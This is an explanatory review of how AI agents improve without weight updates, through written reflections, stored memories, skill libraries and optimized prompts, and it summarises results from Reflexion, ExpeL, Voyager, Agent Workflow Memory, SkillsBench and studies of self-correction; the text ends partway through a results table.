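# AI agents that improve through written lessons, memory and prompt optimization rather than weight updates

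## What does it mean for an agent to learn without weight updates?

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. Training sets its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds to what it reads. An agent is a language model that takes actions in a loop. It reads a situation, runs a command or fills in a form, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Training is the usual way to improve an agent, but an agent's behavior also depends on the text it reads. Giving it a note about a past mistake, a stored procedure or reworded instructions can improve its work without changing its weights.

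The approach relies on a large language model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its input, without further training. Researchers demonstrated this ability in 2020 and called it in-context learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents improve with experience, reports that from 2023 developers also built agents that keep lessons and procedures from one attempt to guide later ones. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift of the same kind, in which developers looked for capability first in a model's weights, then in its prompts, and now increasingly in the software around it.

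Learning without weight updates is appealing partly because it avoids repeated retraining, which takes a lot of computation, can damage abilities the model already had, and offers no reliable way to roll back an error (*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, 2026). With written notes, an operator can simply delete a bad one. But Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues argue in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) that a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its data or its users' needs, and that performance degrades as the text it must read grows longer.

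### Weights, context and harness

The context is all the text a model reads before it produces its next output. A program called the harness, or scaffold, assembles that text, passes the model's chosen actions to the right tools and returns the results. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can therefore behave quite differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

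In symbols, each step of an agent's work looks like this:

action = f(weights, context)

context = prompt + retrieved notes + history of the current task

The prompt holds the standing instructions. The notes come from earlier tasks, and the history grows as the agent works. The output of f is also partly random because the harness usually samples from several possible outputs, so the same weights and context can lead to different actions on different runs. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, including its observations, actions and outcome. A rollout is one sampled attempt, and researchers count rollouts to compare the resources different learning methods use.

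*Continual Learning Exam* puts training and text-based learning into a single update rule. Let θ stand for the weights, s for the state that the harness keeps between tasks, e for new experience, and U for whatever procedure does the updating:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

Training changes the weights θ. If the model is frozen, the rule becomes (θ, s_new) = U(θ, s, e), and everything the agent learns must be stored in s. Some systems change both, such as *ENGRAM* (2026), which trains the model and keeps an external memory. Even when θ is frozen, it stays on the right-hand side because in many methods the model writes the new text. It will probably write a useless lesson if it cannot work out why it failed, and even a good lesson will help little if the model follows instructions badly.

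Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes θ. The model attempts a task several times, a grader gives each rollout a reward, and an optimizer adjusts the weights so that the actions in better-rewarded rollouts become more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, scores each rollout against the others on the same task: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and r is the whole group's rewards. For example, if four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5. Their standard deviation is also 0.5 if one averages the squared distances over all four rollouts, as *Dr. MAS* (2026) does. The scores are then +1, −1, −1 and +1, so training pushes the model towards every action in the first and fourth rollouts and away from every action in the second and third. If all four had succeeded, every score would have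 been zero and the model would have had no signal to learn from. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a common drawback on tasks that are too easy or too hard. GRPO also needs many attempts. The *DeepSeekMath* training run sampled 64 outputs for each question.

### One lesson, start to finish

The text-based methods share a loop of five steps: act, evaluate, write, store or select, retrieve. A small invented case shows each of them.

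A company's agent files expense claims. It receives a restaurant receipt dated 04/03/2026, meaning 4 March, and acts by copying the date into the finance system's form as printed. The system rejects the claim with an invalid-date error, which serves as the evaluation. Elsewhere the evaluator might be a software test, a person, or a second model with a grading guide. The model then reads the trajectory and the error message and writes a lesson: "The finance form accepts dates only as year-month-day. Convert the date on the receipt before submitting." The harness stores this in a file. The next morning a taxi receipt arrives, dated 05/03/2026. The harness searches the file for notes on expense claims and adds the lesson to the context. The agent enters 2026-03-05, and the claim goes through. The weights haven't changed, so if someone deletes the file, the agent goes back to its old error rate.

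The loop can only correct errors that the evaluator catches. Suppose the form had interpreted 04/03/2026 as 3 April and accepted it. The agent would have filed the wrong date, received a success message and had no reason to write anything down. It might even have recorded the mistake as a procedure that works.

Methods differ mostly in how they carry out the middle steps. In the system that *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) examines, one component picks stored skills, a second writes a solution, the benchmark's evaluator runs it, and another component records lessons, though it may record none for a given round. The storing step can be strict or lax. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares a memory that extracts rules from single episodes with one that activates a rule only after several episodes have corroborated it. For the expense agent, the stricter design would need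 at least one more rejected claim before it applied a rule, but it would offer some protection against a lesson drawn from a fluke, such as an outage that produced a misleading error message.

### Reflections, memory, skills and optimized prompts

The text that comes out of the loop takes several forms, and the differences matter for what it can affect.

| Text | What it holds | Who writes it | When the model reads it |
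|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Why an attempt failed and what to do next time: "I copied the date as printed; convert it first" | Usually a model, after seeing the trajectory and its result | On the next attempt at the same task |
| Memory | Anything kept after a task ends: facts, lessons, whole trajectories | A model, or harness code that logs events | In later tasks, when the harness retrieves it |
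| Skill | A procedure in code or prose, such as a function that converts dates | A model or a person | When a task calls for that procedure |
| Optimized prompt | Standing instructions for a whole class of tasks: "Check every field's required format" | A search program, often with a model proposing the wording | On every task the prompt covers |

These categories overlap. A reflection kept after its task ends is a memory, and a skill may be stored with a record of which hotel a manager prefers. Keeping skills separate from other memories is still useful in practice. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeat an analysis as new data arrive, describes ordinary agent memory as a mixture of reusable routines, passing observations, failed code and facts that were true for only one period. An agent that searches such a store may retrieve last month's exchange rate along with the correct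 method for converting currency.

The more often the model reads a text, the more tasks a mistake in it can affect. If retrieval works, the harness retrieves the date lesson for expense claims and little else. The agent reads an optimized prompt on every task, so a bad revision can harm tasks it was already doing well. Prompt optimizers such as GEPA, which has a model study trajectories and propose revisions, therefore compare candidate prompts by score before keeping one. Retrieved notes have a different weakness, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. A note can remain intact in the store but go unused because newer entries outrank it in the search.

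### Learning before and during deployment

The company could run its agent on a batch of old claims, let it collect lessons in a file, freeze the file and then put the agent to work. Or it could start with an empty file and let the agent add lessons as it handles live claims.

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) reports an experiment of the first type, with an agent that must prevent household hazards such as a stove left on. The researchers split 150 episodes into 60 for learning and 90 for testing. After every 20 learning episodes, they froze the memory and ran the agent on the same 90 test episodes, and the share of hazards it dealt with rose each time. A fixed training set lets developers test and read the finished text before anyone depends on it.

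When tasks arrive in a stream, the agent's text is never finished. What the agent learns depends on the order of the tasks, and a bad early lesson affects the trajectories from which it draws later lessons. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes adapting within a single task from carrying what was learned into later tasks. An agent that corrects a date after an error message and then forgets the episode has only adapted within the task.

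A researcher can still measure what an agent has learned from a stream of tasks. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built a stream from ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer from examples the rule that turns one colored grid into another. It has 200 instances of 25 puzzle rules. A rule typically stays active for about three instances, then disappears for about thirty before it may return with a new grid. At the end of the stream, they freeze whatever the learner has kept and test it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* measures learning during the sequence, by copying the stored memories or skills at checkpoints and running the copy on episodes outside the sequence.

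### Retry, similar task, new kind of task

"The agent learned from its mistake" can mean that it succeeded on a second attempt at the restaurant claim, that it got the taxi claim right the next morning, or that it is now better at booking train tickets. People often confuse these three meanings, but each requires different evidence.

Success on a retry is the easiest sign of learning to obtain and to misread. Suppose an agent without notes chooses the right date format half the time. It then has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts, because both fail only a quarter of the time. Anthropic describes the general measure, pass@k, as the likelihood of at least one correct solution in k attempts. It rises with k whether or not the agent has learned anything. If the error message is still in the context, the agent may also fix the date by reading the message, and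 the written lesson may have contributed nothing. For a fair comparison, the baseline should get the same number of attempts and the same error messages, but not the lesson.

This affects how one reads results on retries, including those in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), whose agents retry a failed task with their own reflections in the context. In *Continual Learning Exam*, each task is a series of five work assignments, and an agent must pass one to unlock the next. The paper compares a single submission with a setting in which an agent that fails gets diagnostic feedback and one chance to revise. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, all with frozen weights, the median gain from feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points of assignments completed. That gain combines the effects of the feedback and the second try, and passing an assignment on the second try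 also unlocks the next one.

For a similar task, the test needs a different receipt and the same form. It also needs a no-memory baseline: the same agent on the same claims with nothing carried over. Without one there is no telling whether the lesson mattered, since the taxi company might already print its dates as year-month-day. Lenton and colleagues build this baseline by wiping the learner's state before every puzzle. Their learners pay for wrong answers and for extra examples, so learning shows up as a saving:

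share saved = (baseline's spending − learner's spending) / baseline's spending

A value of 0 means that the stored material made no difference, and a negative value means that it did harm.

Booking train tickets is a new kind of task, and the date lesson might even hurt there, because a booking site that requires the day first would reject a date in the finance system's format. A broader lesson, "find out which format a form requires before typing a date", could help on both sites, but it would leave the agent more to work out on each expense claim. The standard test of generalization uses held-out tasks, which the agent did not see while learning, but how much the test shows depends on how far those tasks differ from the training tasks. In the household-hazard experiment, the 90 test episodes came from the same benchmark as the 60 learning episodes, and the memory began with one example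 for each type of risk. The improvement is therefore good evidence about similar tasks but little evidence about unfamiliar hazards.

Lenton and colleagues separate the two cases more sharply by testing learners on fresh instances of the 25 rules in the stream and, separately, on 100 puzzles whose rules never appeared there. One of their learners prompts the model to write a short program for each rule, stores the program if it reproduces the examples, and runs it when the rule returns. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, this learner spent 65% less than the baseline on the familiar rules. On the unfamiliar ones it spent 3% less, with a 95% interval from −2% to 9%, so the true saving may well be zero. A program written for one rule does not solve puzzles with a different rule.

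## How do agents learn from written reflections on failure?

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues built in 2023 for agents that retry a failed task with notes on what went wrong, divides the work among three components. The actor is the agent itself. The evaluator scores the finished trajectory, and it may be another model, a rule that the researchers wrote, or a comparison with a known answer. The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new one:

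score = evaluator(trajectory)

note = reflect(trajectory, score, memory)

The harness adds the note to the memory, which keeps only the latest one to three notes, and restarts the actor from the beginning. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

An agent may have taken thirty actions, and a score of "fail" doesn't show which one was the mistake, so the self-reflection model has to work that out from the trajectory. In one run on AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, found the mug on desk 1 next to a lamp, then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. The reflection recorded that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the agent should go there first. On the second trial, the agent went to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp.

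### What the evaluator knew

The three best-known Reflexion results rest on quite different kinds of feedback.

| Test | How the harness judged an attempt | Baseline | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld: 134 household tasks, GPT-3 | The simulator reported completion; a rule flagged attempts that kept repeating an action or ran past 30 actions | About 22 points lower, with retries but no notes | 130 of 134 tasks, over 12 rounds of learning |
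| HotPotQA: 100 questions, GPT-4 with Wikipedia search | Exact match with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval: short Python programs, GPT-4 | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | 80%, from a single attempt | 91% |

The AlfWorld baseline was a fair comparison because it could also reset and retry whenever the rule flagged an attempt. It stopped solving new tasks between the sixth and seventh trials.

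HotPotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, the agent was told only whether its answer was correct. It retried a failed question until it had failed three times in a row. Agents without reflections never solved a question they had failed the first time. To test whether the reflection itself helped, Shinn and colleagues gave two agents the relevant passages and the record of their previous attempt, and had one of them also write a reflection. That agent scored 8 percentage points higher.

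On HumanEval, the model wrote its own tests, the harness ran the program against them, and the official tests graded only the final submission. This worked less well on MBPP, a similar set of Python problems, where Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the baseline of 80.1%. Programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP and 1.4% of the time on HumanEval. The agent stops as soon as its tests pass, so if they miss a bug, it submits a wrong program without reflecting on that bug.

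An experiment on 50 hard problems in the Rust programming language measured the effects of tests and written reflections separately. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding tests without reflections left the score at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. Adding reflections without tests lowered it to 52%, because GPT-4 could not tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. The gain and the loss were each four problems, so their exact sizes mean little, but other researchers found the same kind of decline in larger experiments.

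Reflexion also failed in some tests. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no improvement and its notes were unhelpful. With StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, the HumanEval score was 26% with or without reflection.

### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared self-correction with and without outside feedback on whether an answer was right. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again. In one condition, the harness checked each answer against the answer key and stopped once one was correct. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

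| Model and test | First answer | Revision with the answer key | Two rounds of revision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

When an answer key is used to pick out the wrong answers for revision, the right ones stay unchanged, so even random second guesses can raise the score. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the math problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 100 or 200 questions, so the smaller drops could be noise, but GPT-3.5's drop on common-sense questions is too large to be explained that way.

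Huang and colleagues also argued that reviewing answers uses extra computation, so it should outperform other uses of that computation. When several copies of a model criticized each other's math answers, they reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. They also attributed some reported gains to a weak first prompt. In one writing task, the original prompt did not make clear that the text had to include every word on a list, and the review step caught the omissions. When the researchers put that requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the words and revision lowered the figure to 75.1%.

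Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods that relied on correct-answer labels. This seriously weakens the HotPotQA result, since an agent in real use would have no answer key. It weakens the coding result much less, because any coding agent can run its program and learn from the outcome, a kind of feedback that Huang and colleagues recommend.

Newer evidence suggests that models can sometimes correct themselves without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that reviewed their own answers without such feedback, and found an average improvement on every benchmark. The gains were by far the most consistent on SAT, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. Solutions to these formulas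 are hard to find but mechanical to check, so a model can use the formula almost like an answer key. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of SAT cases. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and made 13.25% wrong. The study doesn't compare self-correction with majority voting, so it doesn't answer the objection about compute.

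Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a broader and less favorable test on 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school math and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang also gives a formula that helps to explain why results vary so much. If a is the share of first answers that are right, then:

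change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. At 95% initial accuracy, a model has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a harm rate of 1% cancels out a recovery rate of 19%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially got 1,220 of 1,319 math problems right, then corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on the same problems, with 381 corrections and 44 new errors. Its initial score was only 17.4%, which left many errors to correct and may partly reflect how the harness first posed the questions.

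*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own mistakes at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that the errors strong models still make may be harder. Models also often miss errors in their own output that they would correct in outside text, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls the self-correction blind spot. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across what *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes as 14 open-source models without reasoning training. Models made some of the missing corrections when they had to continue with a word such as "But" or "However". *Cross-Context Review* suggests reviewing work in a fresh session, so that the model reads it as someone else's, though it does not measure the blind spot directly.

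Outside feedback is still the safer choice. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports gains both with and without external resources, but the gains are more consistent when external resources are used.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested a version of Reflexion with newer models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on commands that involve several household devices. On 250 test cases, adding reflection to the same kind of actor changed the score by no more than 1.1 points for any of the six models, well within the margin of error. On 25 cases of recovery from faults such as power cuts, reflection raised some scores and lowered others, again by too little to distinguish from chance. However, this agent reflected partway through a single attempt, whenever a second language model judged that it was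 confused or repeating errors. The null result is therefore better evidence about reflection triggered by another model's judgment than about retrying after the environment has reported a failure.

### From one task to many

The mug example shows why Reflexion's main results concern retries of the same task. "The lamp is on desk 1" is useful because the simulator puts the lamp back on desk 1 for the next trial. In another house, the note would be worthless or misleading. Likewise, the agent solved the 130 AlfWorld tasks through repeated attempts at each, so that number does not measure how well it would do on a new task at the first try.

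In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) aimed to produce lessons that would help an agent on its first try at a task. Their agent first works through a set of training tasks with Reflexion-style retries and stores every trajectory, successful or not. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task to find what made the difference, and reads batches of successes on different tasks to find habits they share. From these it maintains a list of general rules by adding, editing, upvoting or downvoting them. A new rule starts with a count of two. Upvotes and edits raise the count, downvotes lower it, and the harness deletes the rule if its count reaches zero. This gives some protection against a bad rule drawn from a single odd trajectory, but repeatedly rewriting a list of lessons causes other problems.

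For each new task, the agent gets the whole list of rules and the stored successes that most resemble the task, and it has one attempt. On AlfWorld, ExpeL solved 59% of unseen tasks, compared with 40% for the same agent without stored experience and 54% for Reflexion after three retries. These runs used GPT-3.5 and far fewer retries than the original Reflexion experiment, which helps explain why Reflexion scored lower here. On HotPotQA, ExpeL scored 39%, the agent without stored experience 28%, and Reflexion 40%. ExpeL roughly matched Reflexion without anyone grading its answers to the test questions.

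Rules helped more than stored examples on HotPotQA, where agents scored 36% with rules alone and 31% with examples alone. Examples helped more on AlfWorld, with 55% against 50% for rules. This seems reasonable, since AlfWorld's household chores depend on exact sequences of commands that an agent can copy, while HotPotQA's research questions call for general habits. One learned rule was to consider that the answer might already be in what the agent had read, and the agent then gave up less often.

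The HotPotQA gain depended heavily on who wrote the rules. GPT-4 wrote them, and GPT-3.5 carried out the tasks. When GPT-3.5 also wrote the rules, accuracy fell from 39% to 32%, erasing most of the 11-point improvement over the plain agent. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand after studying the agent's mistakes also gave 32%. Feeding the agent's raw reflections into the rule-writing step gave only 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some reflections contained invented explanations that misled the model writing the rules. When an agent retries a task, the next attempt can expose a false explanation, but one that gets into a list of general rules can affect every later task.

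Zhao and colleagues also tried using rules from HotPotQA on FEVER, a fact-checking test. GPT-4 first adapted the rules using a few FEVER examples, and the agent then scored 70%, up from 63%. When GPT-4 adapted the rules without those examples, the agent scored 65%. Both tests use the same Wikipedia search tool, so this is transfer between similar tasks.

### Training models to reflect

All these systems leave the weights unchanged, but later researchers have trained models to reflect, or used reflections to produce better training data. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) does both with small open models. The agent makes three attempts at each training task. A second model, the reflector, reads each failed attempt together with the environment's feedback and writes a corrected version, which the harness keeps only if it passes the environment's check. The researchers first train the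 reflector on pairs of wrong and right attempts, then train the agent on its own successes and the reflector's corrections, and finally deploy the agent without the reflector.

On AlfWorld, training on the agent's own successes raised Llama-2-7B from 8.9% to 37.3%, and adding the corrected attempts raised it to 51.4%. On HotPotQA, the same two steps raised Llama-2-13B from 20.0% to 27.6% and then to 29.6%. The agent reached 28.8% with an untrained reflector, so training the reflector added only 0.8 points, or four of the 500 test questions. Training the reflector had a larger effect on the supply of training data. The system solved 50.8% of the training questions with a trained reflector, 43.7% with an untrained one and 37.1% with none.

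Dou and colleagues also tested their trained reflector without an answer key. A vote among three agent answers and three revised answers scored 32.0% on HotPotQA, slightly above the 30.8% from a vote among six ordinary answers. With the key, the score was 36.8%, so the trained reflector still needed to be told which answers were right.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) study agents whose tools return errors or misleading results. An agent that accepts a plausible but wrong result has little reason to contradict it later in a reflection. They built 557 simulated environments, injected failures collected from real tool use, and ran nine models of different strengths through them. An analyzer model then compared successes and failures on the same tasks and extracted 1,170 recovery rules. To train these rules into the weights, the system goes back to the moment just before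 an agent's first mistake, adds the relevant rule to the context and lets the agent continue. If the continuation succeeds, it becomes training data with the rule deleted from the input, so the model learns to recover without being reminded.

The final stage uses reinforcement learning that, like GRPO, scores each rollout against others on the same task. It also compares the probability the model assigns to each piece of its output with and without the rule in its context, which gives a more detailed signal than success or failure alone. The resulting Qwen3-8B model averages 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, higher than the reflection methods Dong and colleagues tested against it. That score reflects all three stages and a lot of practice with faulty tools, so we can't tell from it how much reflection contributed.

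The claim that reflection needs no training is therefore true only in a narrow sense. A capable model can write useful notes with its weights frozen if something else reports the failure. But the ability to write them comes from earlier training, and StarChat-beta didn't have enough of that ability to benefit from reflection. *Self-Correction Bench* also links the blind spot to training, since models that saw few examples of error correction in training rarely start correcting themselves. Further training can strengthen the skill in small models, but an operator can delete a recovery rule more easily from a file than from the weights.

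## How do agents build and reuse skill libraries?

A skill library stores procedures, so the agent doesn't have to work them out again from old trajectories. ExpeL instead showed its agent whole trajectories from similar past tasks.

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an influential early skill library for an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The game has no fixed goal. Players dig up materials to make tools that let them reach better materials, from wood to stone, iron and diamond. The agent, also called Voyager, ran on GPT-4 with its weights frozen.

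### How Voyager builds its library

Voyager repeats a five-step cycle:

1. **Choose a task.** GPT-4 reads the agent's inventory, surroundings, health and past successes and failures, then proposes a next task such as "Craft 1 stone pickaxe". The prompt asks for something new but not too hard. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
2. **Write a program.** GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt includes basic functions that the researchers wrote by hand, such as one for mining a block, and up to five skills from the library.
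3. **Run and check it.** The harness runs the function and returns any programming errors, along with messages from the game, such as that the agent needs two more planks. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, looks at the agent's state and decides whether the task succeeded. If it didn't, the critic suggests a fix. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
4. **Store it.** If the critic accepts the result, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the function. The harness turns this into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and files the program under it.
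5. **Retrieve it.** For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to proceed. The harness combines this with feedback from the game and finds the five skills whose descriptions match best. In a check of 309 samples, the relevant skill was among those five 96.5% of the time.

Skills build on each other because one function can call another. For instance, the skill for smelting five pieces of raw iron checks the inventory for a furnace and calls a furnace-making function if there isn't one.

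### How much did the library help?

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general-purpose agents that they adapted to Minecraft: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions; Reflexion; and AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals. Each agent ran three times, for up to 160 rounds of prompting per run. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. The table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool from each material.

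| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct and Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since they come from a few runs with a GPT-4 model from March 2023. Voyager's most striking advantage was making a wooden tool about 15 times faster than AutoGPT, but it was almost as fast without the library. The library may have helped more later, when the agent without it tended to stop finding new items. But the difference for iron tools is small compared with the variation between runs, and the diamond result comes from a single successful run.

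The researchers then emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it hadn't done before, such as making a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its skill library and in 11 of 12 without it. AutoGPT failed every time by itself but succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library. The library mainly made Voyager faster, cutting a golden sword from 30 rounds to 18 and a bucket of lava from 27 to 21. The skills worked on a new map, though the rules of the game were the same.

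Much of Voyager's remaining advantage probably came from GPT-4's existing knowledge of Minecraft. The curriculum relied on that knowledge to put tasks in a sensible order, and using a random order instead cut the number of items found by 93%. The system could also look up facts in a Minecraft wiki, but Wang and colleagues considered this optional because GPT-3.5 had good knowledge of the game. The models' knowledge was still far from perfect, as the curriculum sometimes included copper swords, which don't exist in the game, and GPT-4 tried to use cobblestone as fuel.

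The experiments can't show how much this knowledge contributed. The researchers removed or replaced six parts of the system, but none of these changes took away what the models knew. The closest was using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to write the code. GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many items, but it was also a better programmer. A cleaner test would rename the items and change the recipes, so that facts learned in training no longer helped.

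### Procedures that an agent reads

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gave web-browsing agents procedures to read instead of programs to run. Each procedure, or workflow, has a stated goal and a series of steps. Each step describes what is on the page, explains what to do and gives the command, so a workflow is mostly prose with some code.

A model writes the workflows by looking through past trajectories for routines that are likely to recur. It might extract "search for a product" from a request to buy dry cat food and have it delivered, replacing "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name. The harness keeps a separate collection of workflows for each website and adds it to the agent's context when the agent works on that site.

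If example trajectories are available, the system can write its workflows in advance. Otherwise it writes them as the agent works through a stream of tasks. After each attempt, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, and the system extracts workflows only from attempts judged successful. New workflows can extend old ones. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name, then used those steps to look up a place's zip code and stored the longer routine.

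On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on five websites, GPT-4 solved 35.5% with this method. A baseline with the same view of each page but no workflows solved 15.0%, and a version of that baseline that could also read the page's underlying code solved 23.5%. Many WebArena tasks share a template, so a second test used only one task per template. The workflow agent still led, with 33.2% against 20.5%.

### Code or prose?

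The format of workflows hardly matters if the agent only reads them. When Wang, Mao and colleagues rewrote the commands as plain sentences, the share of correct steps on Mind2Web, another web-navigation test, changed from 45.1% to 45.4%. The format matters more when the harness can run the stored procedure directly.

A harness can test code before storing it. Running the code exposes errors such as a wrong item name or a missing function, and the learner in *Continual-ARC* kept a program only if it reproduced the examples. But a program can run without errors and still fail at its task, so Voyager also used a critic to check whether the task was done. Without the critic, Voyager found 73% fewer items.

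A successful run tests a skill only under the conditions of that run. One of Voyager's published skills makes planks from logs. It checks which kind of log the agent has and, if there is none, mines one. It doesn't check again after mining, so it tries to craft planks of an undefined kind and fails. The bug doesn't appear if the agent already has a log, which is presumably how the skill passed the critic's check.

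Prose skills are harder to test than code because a model has to follow them. *Agent Workflow Memory* uses a judge to check the original trajectory but doesn't check the workflow that the model writes from it, and the judge's errors can lead to bad workflows. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the text itself. Its agent repairs faulty programs using a 360-character skill. When a model proposes a new version of the skill, the agent repairs the same programs with each version. The harness keeps the new version only if tests that the agent hasn't seen show a reliable improvement, with no meaningful loss on earlier kinds of task. This takes many more model calls than running a function once, and the result may not hold for a different model.

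Voyager finds stored skills by searching their written descriptions rather than their code. *Agent Workflow Memory* instead loads every workflow for a website, which is practical only while the collection is small.

Loading a skill on tasks it wasn't written for can also do harm. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the agent averaged 0.775 with no skill updates. Its average fell to 0.713 when it read its newly accepted skill on every task, but rose to 0.816 when it read the skill only on the kind of task it was written for. Their harness supplied task labels, which an agent in ordinary use might lack. In a separate comparison, choosing skills by word overlap instead of by label lowered the average score by 0.026.

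A function, by contrast, has no effect on the world until the agent calls it. The drawback is that the agent may not call it. When Wang, Mao and colleagues turned their workflows into functions, the agent used them in only 18.5% of tasks.

Code and prose also fail differently when the environment changes. Typing "New York" into a flight search often brings up a list of nearby airports. A function that fills in the form in a fixed order can't choose from that list, because it runs without looking at the page between steps. An agent following prose sees the list and can pick an airport, but it may also follow its instructions too closely. On Mind2Web, agents with workflows chose the right part of the page more often but the right action slightly less often, possibly because they followed steps that didn't suit the page.

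Suppose the finance system used by the expense agent from earlier renamed its date field. A stored function would probably stop with an error, while an agent reading instructions might find the new field. A change that produced no error message would go undetected in either case.

### Skill files in 2025 and 2026

Coding agents now use a skill format that combines prose and code. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes an Agent Skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file. The file begins with the skill's name and a description of what it does and when to use it, followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents.

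The agent loads a skill in stages to save space in its context. At startup it reads only the skill's name and description, which take about 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). If the description fits the task, the agent reads the instructions, which should be under 5,000 tokens, and it opens the other files only when it needs them. Voyager's harness found skills by comparing embeddings, but here the model chooses a skill by reading the descriptions, so it may overlook a good skill whose description is vague.

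The format spread quickly. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 2 million skills in public collections, up from 37,000 in a January 2026 snapshot. The count may include some skills more than once, since they removed duplicates only within each source. Anyone can publish a skill, including a malicious one.

Most skill files are short. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) reports a median of 1,678 tokens for skills in central registries and 1,114 for skills that people keep for their own use. Their quality is less clear. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected advice on writing skills from 29 sources and found that over 99% of files broke at least one recommendation. Almost any file would break at least one recommendation from a collection that large, so the figure is weak evidence about whether the skills work.

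### Do people write better skills than models?

*SkillsBench* measures more directly how much skills help agents. It has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, each graded by automated tests. Li and colleagues ran each task three times without skills and three times with skills that contributors had written or taken from public collections. The skills had to explain how to handle a type of problem without giving away the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, adding skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

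For three of those combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills before each task, then attempt the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | −8.1 points |
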